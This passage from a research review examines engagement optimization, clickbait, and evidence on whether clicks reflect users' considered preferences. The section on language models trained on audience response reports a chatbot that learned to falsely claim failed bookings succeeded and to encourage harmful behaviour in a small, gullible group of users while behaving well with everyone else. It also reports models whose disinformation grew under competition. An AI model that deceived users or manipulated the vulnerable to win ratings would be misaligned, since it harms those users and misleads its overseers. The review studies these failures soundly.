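| Content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| p = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| p = 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| p = 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| p above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
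| p = 0, q raised to 14/15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company could lengthen sessions from 10 items to 15 by making its content more moreish or by making it interesting for longer. Session length would be the same either way, but the first change would eliminate the user's entire benefit from visiting, while the second would increase it by 50%.

If the company kept raising p, the moreishness of its content, sessions would get longer and longer until the user suddenly quit. The user in this model can foresee how a visit will go, and stays away once it would do more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the longest sessions always leave the user with a utility of 0, about to leave for good. If the user still gained anything from visiting, the company could make sessions longer by raising p a little more.

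This happens in the model even though the company aims only at its users' welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would make the same mistake if they had only the same data.

Moreishness can also come with quality, since what makes a series hard to stop watching may also make it good. Suppose that every increase of 0.1 in p also raises v by 0.1. Session length and utility then rise together until p reaches about 0.68, where the session lasts 12 items and utility is 9.7, nearly double its starting value. Beyond that point, sessions keep lengthening to about 24 items while utility falls to 0. A company that checked early on would find that longer sessions went with happier users, and might then rely on session length long after the relationship had reversed.

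Even without impulse, sessions can get longer and leave users worse off if people need more items to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. If v is 1.2, q is 14/15 and p is 0, the session again lasts 15 items, but utility is 3, compared with 5 for the original 10 items. A chatbot that holds back part of its answer, as ChatGPT did with its teasers, could lengthen a conversation in much the same way.

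Engagement works well as a target if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, the content that maximizes engagement gives users nearly as much value as the best content available. A library of short tutorials might come close to meeting them.

The model doesn't include curiosity. It could represent a cliffhanger as an increase in p, but p stays the same throughout a session, whereas curiosity about a verdict normally ends when the viewer hears it. An extension of the model comes closest, by letting users choose from several titles or thumbnails, any of which might trigger the impulse before they have seen the content. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering it, the chance that at least one will is 47% on a page with six thumbnails and 72% on a page with twelve. A wider choice also helps the reflective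 mind find something better, so the best number for the user isn't necessarily small. But a company that picks the number by testing session length will usually show more thumbnails than is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions.

The model also treats the reflective mind's preferences as the user's real ones, which Infante and colleagues would dispute, and ignores any pleasure the impulsive mind gets from the extra items. If each unwanted item were worth half as much as the time it takes, utility at p = 0.8 would be 3 instead of 1. On the other hand, the model may be too optimistic about people's foresight. Someone who underestimated how moreish an app was might keep visiting at p = 0.9. They would watch 19 items a session and end up 4 units worse off than if they had stayed away.

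### Creators who compete for the ranking

A ranking also affects what people make. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming, which covers clickbait and other tricks that raise engagement but make the content worse for users. A simple version of the model has three equations:

benefit to user = baseline + quality − gaming

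engagement = quality + gaming

cost to creator = quality + γ × gaming

The baseline is the benefit a user gets from content made with no effort. γ (gamma) is the effort that gaming takes relative to quality, and it is below 1 because adding a sensational phrase takes less work than checking facts. Each creator makes one item. The user would accept any item with a benefit of at least 0. The platform recommends the most engaging of these, and that item's creator earns 1.

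In this model, the items with the most gaming also have the most quality. Suppose the baseline is 1, so a user will accept an item with no quality if it has at most 1 unit of gaming. Gaming raises engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators add quality only after they reach that limit. Each further unit of gaming then requires a unit of quality to keep the item acceptable, so an item with 1.5 units of gaming has 0.5 units of quality, and an item with 2 has 1. This may be one reason that carefully researched articles often have teasing headlines. If users differ in how much gaming they tolerate, the pattern holds only among items aimed at the same kind of user.

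Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated the top tweets in their personalized and chronological feeds. They measured a tweet's gaming by how angry its author seemed and its quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the personalized feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political tweets, the correlations were 0.05 and almost 0.

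This is weak support for the theory. The correlations are small, which the researchers think may be because participants used the anger scale differently. A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. If anger makes people more likely to react, angry tweets would collect more favourites even if they were no better than the rest.

The model's other results concern how well users do. With two creators and a baseline of 1, the equations give these averages:

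| How the platform recommends | Quality of the recommended item | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, when gaming is free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, when gaming costs half as much as quality (γ = 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |

Quality falls when gaming becomes more expensive because creators need both to compete, and none of them will spend more than the 1 they could earn. When gaming is free, they can spend the full 1 on quality. When γ is 0.5, an item with 4/3 units of gaming and 1/3 of a unit of quality already costs 1, so nobody offers more quality than that. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would no longer have to work out how to game them.

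In this example, users would not benefit from the extra quality because the gaming that comes with it cancels it out. They are slightly better off when gaming is harder for creators, even though they see less quality, because some creators then use less gaming than users would accept.

Users do best in this example when the platform recommends at random. Creators then gain nothing from quality or gaming, so they put in no effort and the user keeps the whole baseline. Under engagement ranking, their competition uses up that baseline. This result assumes that the random choice includes only items the user would accept, that all users are alike, and that content made without effort is already worth having. If the baseline is 0 or less, users get nothing under either method. Immorlica and colleagues also show that with two kinds of user, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random recommendation.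 Real creators also have reasons to do good work besides being recommended.

Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. When users differ widely in how much gaming they tolerate, each creator aims at one narrow group and has little reason to invest in reaching it. A company that cared only about advertising revenue might then prefer to rank by quality, if it could measure quality.

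The model fits curiosity gap headlines imperfectly because it assumes that users can judge an item, including how much gaming it contains, before they choose it. In the model, the risk that users will refuse an item limits gaming. When a headline withholds the answer, readers can't judge the item until they click, so this risk limits gaming only if disappointed readers stop visiting the site.

### Language models trained on audience response

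Language models can now write candidate content as well as rank it. Of the studies that train models on what audiences respond to, those on headlines are the most relevant to curiosity. Those on social media posts and chatbots mostly concern engagement or approval in general.

In an early attempt, *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a scorer to distinguish online headlines that had drawn many comments from plain machine-written summaries, then rewarded a headline-writing model for high scores. Maximizing the score alone selected for the scorer's errors, producing unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. The researchers got better results by balancing the reward against imitation of human headlines, and people judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational.

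Meta used a similar safeguard when it trained a model to write advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model that learned from past advertisements with the same image but different text. The writing model then maximized roughly this:

predicted performance − β × drift from the original model − α × length

The second term limits how far training can go to get higher predictions, and so how far it can exploit the predictor's mistakes. β and α only set the size of the two penalties, neither of which depends on whether people were glad they clicked.

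The clearest evidence about clickbait comes from Upworthy's archive of A/B tests. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that when researchers trained a language model on the results, the share of the model's headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and its vocabulary narrowed. Sudhir's slides on the same work, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026), report that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. "Shocking" may well have helped in some of Upworthy's tests, but most of the headlines it competed against didn't use it. It would presumably lose its effect on a site that used it in nearly half its headlines.

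Some of the patterns such a model learns may be due to chance. Sudhir's slides show two headlines for an article on the death penalty. The one ending with the teasing words "But This?" had a 38% higher clickthrough rate, which Sudhir attributes to framing. But the headlines got 26 and 19 clicks from about 3,000 views each, and a gap of seven clicks could easily be luck.

*LOLA* (2024) offers a way to limit such errors. It treats a language model's prediction like the result of a small earlier test, so real clicks gradually outweigh it. This corrects wrong predictions about which headline people will click, but not misinterpretations of those clicks.

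The researchers who found the "shocking" result tried to teach their model why headlines work. Another language model proposed explanations for why the winning headlines won, and the researchers kept the explanations that improved headlines across the whole training set. Human evaluators preferred the new headlines 38% of the time and those from the ordinary trained model 31.5% of the time. The new headlines also contained less clickbait and hyperbole. However, *From What Works to Why It Works* lists curiosity gaps among the kinds of explanation the model can learn from. The method may therefore replace crude teasers with more skilful ones that would irritate readers less but could still win clicks by withholding information.

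*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a headline-writing system that Baidu has deployed on a platform with more than 100 million daily users. A language model writes several headlines for each item, and a second model picks one for each user. The first model's reward includes predicted clicks, variety and a penalty for headlines that are unfaithful to the content.

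In A/B tests, the system raised the clickthrough rate by 2.57% and dwell time by 0.87%. If dwell time here means the total time people spent reading, the time per click fell by about 1.7%, as one would expect if the extra readers were less interested. The penalty for unfaithful headlines wouldn't apply to a headline that is accurate but leaves out the main point. Because the second model learns what each user clicks on, it could learn to show teasers mainly to the people who find them hardest to resist.

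*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for an audience more broadly. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the two small models on the winning messages. In one version, the small models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

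The most striking result was on social media, where the second kind of training raised the share of posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen, one of the two models. Its posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time. One trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. But for the other model, Llama, the share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, usually by at most one or two percentage points.

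At least some of what the models had learned influenced people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That test covered only sales. In the social media task, "engagement" meant that a simulated reader preferred one post to another. El and Zou didn't measure curiosity, and a made-up death toll misleads readers but doesn't withhold information from them.

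Optimizing for explicit approval can be risky too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

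In another task, the simulated users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The researchers had described these users as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to identify, and such users might be harder for a real chatbot to spot. Still, a company that looked at averages could miss serious harm, because the chatbot would behave well with 98% of users. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

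These studies used simulated users, but Meta trained its chatbot on data from real ones. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from annotators who compared replies for how engaging they were. Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, and used it to help select training examples. A companion app's "one more thing" would score well on that measure, because people have to reply to hear what it is. Nie and colleagues judged each version by how often and how much people used it, so a conversation prolonged by such a hook would count as a success, though this doesn't mean Meta's chatbot learned to use hooks.

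## Evidence that engagement and considered preference differ

The two-item example and the model of long sessions both assume that people sometimes do things online that they would not choose on reflection. Researchers can test this assumption in four main ways, each with weaknesses.

| Evidence | What would suggest a gap | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after viewing | People engage more with some items but don't rate them higher | People may give answers that flatter them, and usually rate only what they opened |
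| Choices made in advance | People plan to watch less than they go on to watch | Someone planning at noon can't feel what they will want at 11 p.m. |
| Willingness to pay for limits | People give up money for a tool that restricts them | They may be curious about the tool or want to please the researcher |
| Regret | People wish they had done something else | Sensible choices can turn out badly, and regretting an evening doesn't identify which part was the mistake |

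Infante and colleagues might deny that any of these measures reveals a true preference. But if several of them differed from engagement in the same direction, clicks would be hard to defend as a substitute for all of them.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, using ratings from 806 regular Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

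The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row has both the evidence for a gap and the main evidence that the gap isn't large. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, a standard deviation can't exceed 1. The political result is therefore equivalent to at most 18 in every 100 tweets dropping by one step, such as from "yes" to "indifferent". For tweets in general, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking picked. Twitter's own experiments found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so outside politics both measures favored it.

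Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see among the 20 or so they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, and its readers felt happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement ranking, but about as much towards the other side. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

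The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People might have welcomed polite posts from their opponents if more had been available. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because it can contain accounts that people found through the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Nature Asia, turning the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, but turning it off had little effect on whom they followed.

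Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 Americans about their values instead of about individual posts. A language model identified which of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security, each post in a person's feed expressed. The researchers then compared how people ranked the values with how strongly the posts expressed them, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

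Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts matched theirs worse than chance (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats than for Republicans, whose figure was slightly positive in a replication.

People's likes and reposts matched their values much better than their replies did. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for likes and reposts, but were −0.07 for Democrats' replies and 0.06 for Republicans'. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and that X, which had weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, then shows them more such posts. This is plausible, but the data on individual engagement included only about 65 replies. People may also want to read posts that conflict with their values, for instance to find out what their opponents are planning.

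### Paying to use the phone less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered about 2,000 American adults choices that, unlike ratings, had consequences for them. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they used each one.

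The researchers offered a random group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Its members still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

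Another randomly assigned group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit as soon as they reached it, though many could get extra time after a delay of up to 20 minutes. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Setting limits was optional, but 78% of the group still had limits below their earlier use in the final weeks. People are unlikely to keep limits that long out of novelty or politeness.

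On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. The limits saved them 22 minutes a day, so that comes to about 55 cents per hour saved. The preference for using the phone less seems real but not very strong.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because their model adds the long-run effect of habit. If someone uses an app less today, they want it less tomorrow, so their use keeps falling until it settles at a lower level. The experiment measured the 22 minutes, but the other 26 depend on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. Most of the alternatives the researchers tried gave larger estimates.

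The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and participants volunteered through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The surveys also guided people in setting limits that matched their ideal use. The researchers expect that simply adding the feature to a phone would have had less effect.

The surveys came closest to measuring regret when they asked participants about their phone use over the previous three weeks. More than half said they had used their phones too much and, on average, would have liked to use them 34% less. Another 42% said they had used them the right amount. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook but no less on news, email or maps. These answers concern hours of use, so they don't show which posts or videos people would rather have skipped.

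### Rushed choices

If acting on impulse causes the gap, an algorithm trained on rushed choices should reflect people's considered preferences less well than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this with racial and gender bias in *Automating Automaticity*. They asked people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, with randomly assigned names that suggested each recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes, which the researchers said was plenty.

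The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. The table shows how much people favoured films recommended by someone from their own group, and how many places higher the resulting algorithm ranked those films.

| Experiment | Condition | Advantage in people's choices | Advantage in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (981 people) | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
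| First | Unrushed | 1.4 points | About 1 place |
| Second (753 white men) | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |
| Second | Unrushed | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |

The first experiment fits the theory. In the second, people showed no clear bias under either condition, but both algorithms were biased. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which makes a faint pattern easier to detect, and that a ranking can turn small differences in clicks into large differences in position. But this doesn't explain why the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased when the rushed participants were, if anything, slightly less biased. Chance is a likely reason, since the estimates of people's bias were imprecise.

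Agan (2025) registered a plan for a larger test with 1,600 white men, designed to detect an effect of at least 2.1 percentage points from rushing. The effect in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger test could miss it.

Agan and colleagues also looked for the same pattern on Facebook by asking 662 American users how much they wanted to see each friend's post near the top of their feeds. Among posts that people wanted equally, Facebook ranked those from friends of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.1 places. They found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which users said they considered more carefully than posts. However, the two systems differ in many other ways, and for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted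 to see them.

In a smaller group of 104 users, friends of their own race had written 45% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to. Their engagement favoured their own race more than their stated preferences did. In the Twitter study, by contrast, stated preferences excluded political opponents. Reflection may therefore make people more open to some groups and less open to others.

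### Feeds that rank posts differently

Simulated feeds can't show whether people would be happier after months of using a different feed. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 people used one of three randomly assigned feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts.

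Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. William Brady, who led the study, said this counts against the assumption that people enjoy a platform less when it shows them fewer of the toxic posts they like to click on. The experiment is informative because the researchers built the engagement feed themselves and knew what it was maximizing. But Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have been especially tired of political fights after that election.

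A larger experiment had less encouraging results for users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Some people kept the platforms' usual rankings, and others got one of five alternatives. These included one that promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, one that added reliable news, and one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes.

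On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans, but also lowered people's ratings of their experiences on the platforms by 0.038 standard deviations. Their well-being did not measurably change. Ratings fell mainly because of the added news and the posts challenging stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may have found this material unpleasant, or missed the posts it replaced. The ranking that demoted insults and outrage did not significantly lower ratings.

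The researchers designed these rankings to reduce political hostility, not to give people what they would choose on reflection. The results still show that moving away from engagement ranking doesn't automatically please users. The changes in use were tiny. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its usual ranking wasn't maximizing time on the site, so comparing it with an alternative isn't a clean test of engagement optimization.

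### Why people keep coming back

People return every day to services they complain about, which is a good reason to doubt that engagement and considered preference differ very much. Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of six apps. Participants still used the apps for nearly an hour and a half a day, turning down about $3.65 a day. Those who cut their use reported better concentration, but their happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety did not clearly change. If the 56 minutes they gave up had been making them miserable, one would expect a bigger improvement.

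Habit may explain some of this. Also, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning suggests that a visit was worthwhile overall, but not that every minute was. Someone might value the first 20 minutes on Instagram at $5 and the next 40 at nothing. It would make sense for her to keep coming back, but she would be better off leaving earlier.

Stated preferences may be idealized too. A Twitter user might say she doesn't want angry political tweets because she likes to think of herself as above them. Agan and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by asking 50 participants what they thought the Facebook study was about. None mentioned race, so they were probably not hiding racial preferences on purpose. But people can exaggerate how much they want to see serious or worthy posts without knowing a study's purpose.

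The phone limits are less open to this objection because people who set them had to live with them. Only about 4% permanently opted out. Even so, people may have set limits because they wanted to see themselves as disciplined, and the benefits they reported may partly reflect satisfaction at keeping to a plan.

### How much of the gap is due to curiosity

Little of this evidence concerns curiosity. A tweet usually displays its whole message, so someone who replies has already read it and may be acting out of anger rather than curiosity. The Bluesky experiment and the one by Stray and colleagues mostly concern outrage and political hostility, and Agan and colleagues studied prejudice. The phone experiment covers everything people did on six apps, and its 31% estimate doesn't separate use prompted by a teaser from use prompted by boredom or a message from a friend.

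Social pressure can also keep people on a service they would rather leave. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of research on Australia's ban on social media for young teenagers, only about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds complied, while about two-thirds would have had to comply for them to consider it worthwhile. A girl who stays on Instagram because her friends are there might prefer that they all leave, and her use doesn't show whether its videos arouse her curiosity.

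The companion-app experiment with the "one more thing" hook comes closer, because it measured curiosity separately from enjoyment. But it couldn't show whether what the hook promised would have been worth staying for, since users never heard it. Research on clickbait has a similar limitation. Vijaykumar's participants rated social media posts without reading any linked articles, and the Hyderabad researchers measured reading time, not satisfaction.

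To isolate curiosity, an experiment would have to change how much a link withholds and keep everything else the same. A news app could randomly show each reader one of three links to the same article:

- A summary headline.
- A teaser that leaves out the main fact.
- The same teaser with the missing fact printed underneath.

The second and third links would share the same picture, subject and emotional words, and neither would show likes or friends' names. Random assignment would make readers' habits similar across the groups, so if the second link got more clicks than the third, the missing fact would be the reason.

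Those extra clicks wouldn't all be mistakes, because some readers would want the fact and have no other way to get it. The researchers should therefore survey a random sample of everyone who saw each link, including people who didn't click. They could ask whether readers felt their time in the app had been well spent and whether they regretted opening anything. After a few weeks of seeing all three kinds of link, readers could choose whether the app should show the missing facts from the next day on. The researchers could measure how much readers cared by offering small payments for accepting one setting or the other.

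The experiment would need about 140,000 readers per link to reliably detect a difference as large as the one predicted for the most concrete of Upworthy's tests. That is feasible for a large publisher but not for most laboratories.

If the teaser got more clicks but its readers were less satisfied and paid to have the facts printed, that would be good evidence that curiosity had led them to click against their considered preferences. If they paid to keep the facts hidden, they probably enjoyed being teased, and their clicks would be a better guide to their preferences than critics of clickbait assume.

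## Better signals, design changes and law

Platforms have already decided that clicks are a misleading signal. Since 2012 they have tried counting watch time, demoting clickbait and asking users what they think, while researchers and lawmakers have proposed larger changes. Most of these remedies correct a real error, but they also give publishers or platforms a new metric to optimize.

### From clicks to watch time

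On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time rather than views the main factor in its recommendations, according to Business Insider. YouTube said its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Views fell after the change, but just as many people visited the site, and by May the average watch time had risen to four minutes, from one minute a year earlier. Other things also changed over that year, so the switch may not account for the whole increase.

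Suppose three videos promise to show how to fix a dripping tap, and 100 people see the thumbnail of each.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows the repair | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Shows it in the first minute | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Promises it, then shows it in the ninth minute | 10 | 8 | 80 |

Ranking by watch time instead of clicks moves the useless video from first place to last, as YouTube wanted. But it also puts the video that keeps people waiting in first place, even though its viewers learn no more than the second video's viewers and learn it eight minutes later.

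YouTube warned creators that padding could backfire, because bored viewers leave. It also said it was optimizing for longer viewing sessions, including whatever people watched next. That helps the second video if its viewers watch something else afterward. But someone who puts down the phone to fix the tap ends the session, so the most helpful video may get little credit. A video that ends on an unanswered question and links to part two does well by the same measure.

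YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, that is true only until moreishness, the urge to consume more, keeps people longer than they want to stay.

### Facebook's demotion of clickbait

Facebook announced its first major change against clickbait in August 2014. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that clickbait posts got many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher in the feed. In a survey, however, people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before they clicked. This preference conflicted with the click data, although El-Arini and Tang didn't publish the survey's wording or the number of respondents, and few people would say they wanted a less helpful headline.

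Facebook added two signals to its ranking. One was whether people spent time away from Facebook after clicking a link or came straight back. The other compared the number of clicks with the number of people who liked, commented on or shared the post. Many clicks and few reactions suggested that the article had disappointed its readers.

Both signals can help identify empty articles, but both can be wrong. A reader who comes back after ten seconds may have found the missing fact, and publishers could keep that reader longer by moving the fact to the bottom of the page. The comparison with likes works badly for articles people prefer to read in private, such as one about the symptoms of bowel cancer.

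Two years later, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) reported that the change had helped but that publishers were still relying on clickbait. This time Facebook judged the headlines themselves. Its staff classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information needed to understand the article and whether they exaggerated the article's content. A system then learned which phrases were common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does. Facebook demoted links from sites and pages that consistently used such headlines, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

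Filtering by headline avoids the need to guess why someone came back after ten seconds, but publishers can learn which phrases to avoid. A filter would probably catch "You'll Never Believe What the Council Will Close in June" but have more trouble with "A Much-Loved Local Building Has Weeks Left", which withholds just as much information without a stock phrase. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, making such tricks harder can also lower the quality of what creators make.

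### Asking users

Surveys can collect information that behaviour doesn't show directly, such as whether viewers found a video worth watching. The main practical problem is that people answer very few surveys for the number of videos they watch.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one solution. In a random share of viewing sessions, Facebook asks people to answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5 for the video they have just seen. It trains a small model to predict these answers from the main ranking model's forecasts of behaviour and information about the user and the video. Facebook can then estimate the answer for videos that nobody has rated. It gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and moves those with low predicted interest down.

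Meta compared this model with the rule it had previously used to guess people's interests.

| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: all guesses that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: videos it called a match that people agreed matched | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: matching videos that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The earlier rule was wrong about more than half of the videos it identified as matching people's interests. The new model is better but still wrong about more than a third of its own matches. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

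These results suggest that Facebook had been showing people many videos they didn't find interesting, and that correcting this was also good for business. They are weaker evidence about curiosity, because a fan of a television series might truthfully say that a video about a feud between its actors matched their interests "a great deal" and still regret staying up to watch it. The survey model also relies partly on predicted engagement, so it may miss differences between two videos that people watch and like equally.

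### Who answers the survey

Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that people were more likely to respond to surveys when they were satisfied. A company that didn't correct for this would overestimate how happy its users are and have the least information about those it served worst.

The usual correction for uneven survey response rates weights each answer by one divided by the estimated probability of getting it. If regular users answer a survey 10% of the time and occasional users answer 2% of the time, each regular user's answer gets a weight of 10 and each occasional user's answer gets a weight of 50.

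| | Regular users | Occasional users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People who are satisfied | 800 | 400 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Answers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Satisfied answers | 80 | 8 | 88 (73%) |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 | |
| Satisfied answers after weighting | 800 | 400 | 1,200 (60%) |

The weights recover the true figure here because satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If dissatisfied occasional users skip the survey more often than satisfied ones, the weighted figure will still be too high. A company can't easily detect this, because it doesn't know how the people who skipped the survey felt.

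TikTok uses the same correction. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a model that estimates how likely each user is to submit a survey, partly from how many they have submitted before. TikTok asks people whether they liked a video, and separately whether it was suitable for the platform. After TikTok added the predicted answers to its ranking, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

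TikTok adds its predictions of survey answers to its existing scores for actions such as liking and following, so it still has to decide how much weight to give them. If the weight is small enough, the surveys would improve the ranking only where they agreed with the engagement scores or where those scores were nearly tied.

Systems can also learn to raise survey scores without improving what the surveys are meant to measure. The chatbot that lied about failed bookings learned to do so because lying earned it good ratings from simulated users. A video feed has less opportunity to deceive people about what they have just watched, but it could still learn to favour worthy videos that people like to be seen approving of.

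### Which question to ask

The wording of a survey question matters a great deal. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries. They asked one group whether a video matched their interests, another whether it had been worth their time, and a third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. The survey could appear even after people skipped a video, so the answers didn't come only from those who chose to watch.

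The researchers, who work at Meta, then tested whether the answers helped to predict who would come back the next day.

| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other data, without a survey | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| The same, plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. A company that chose its survey questions by how well they predicted retention would therefore drop "Was this video worth your time?", the question that comes closest to measuring what people prefer on reflection. But its answers are still worth considering even if they don't predict whether people return the next day, because people may come back out of habit to an app that wastes their time. Some of those who say they are "very likely"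 to return may also be predicting that habit rather than recommending the content.

Bakhshi and colleagues also used predicted answers to the "likely to return" question to rank videos in a 14-day A/B test. Sessions per user rose by only about 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The second result suggests people preferred the new ranking, at least slightly. The researchers acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week test can't establish whether users benefit in the long run.

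### Learning from return visits

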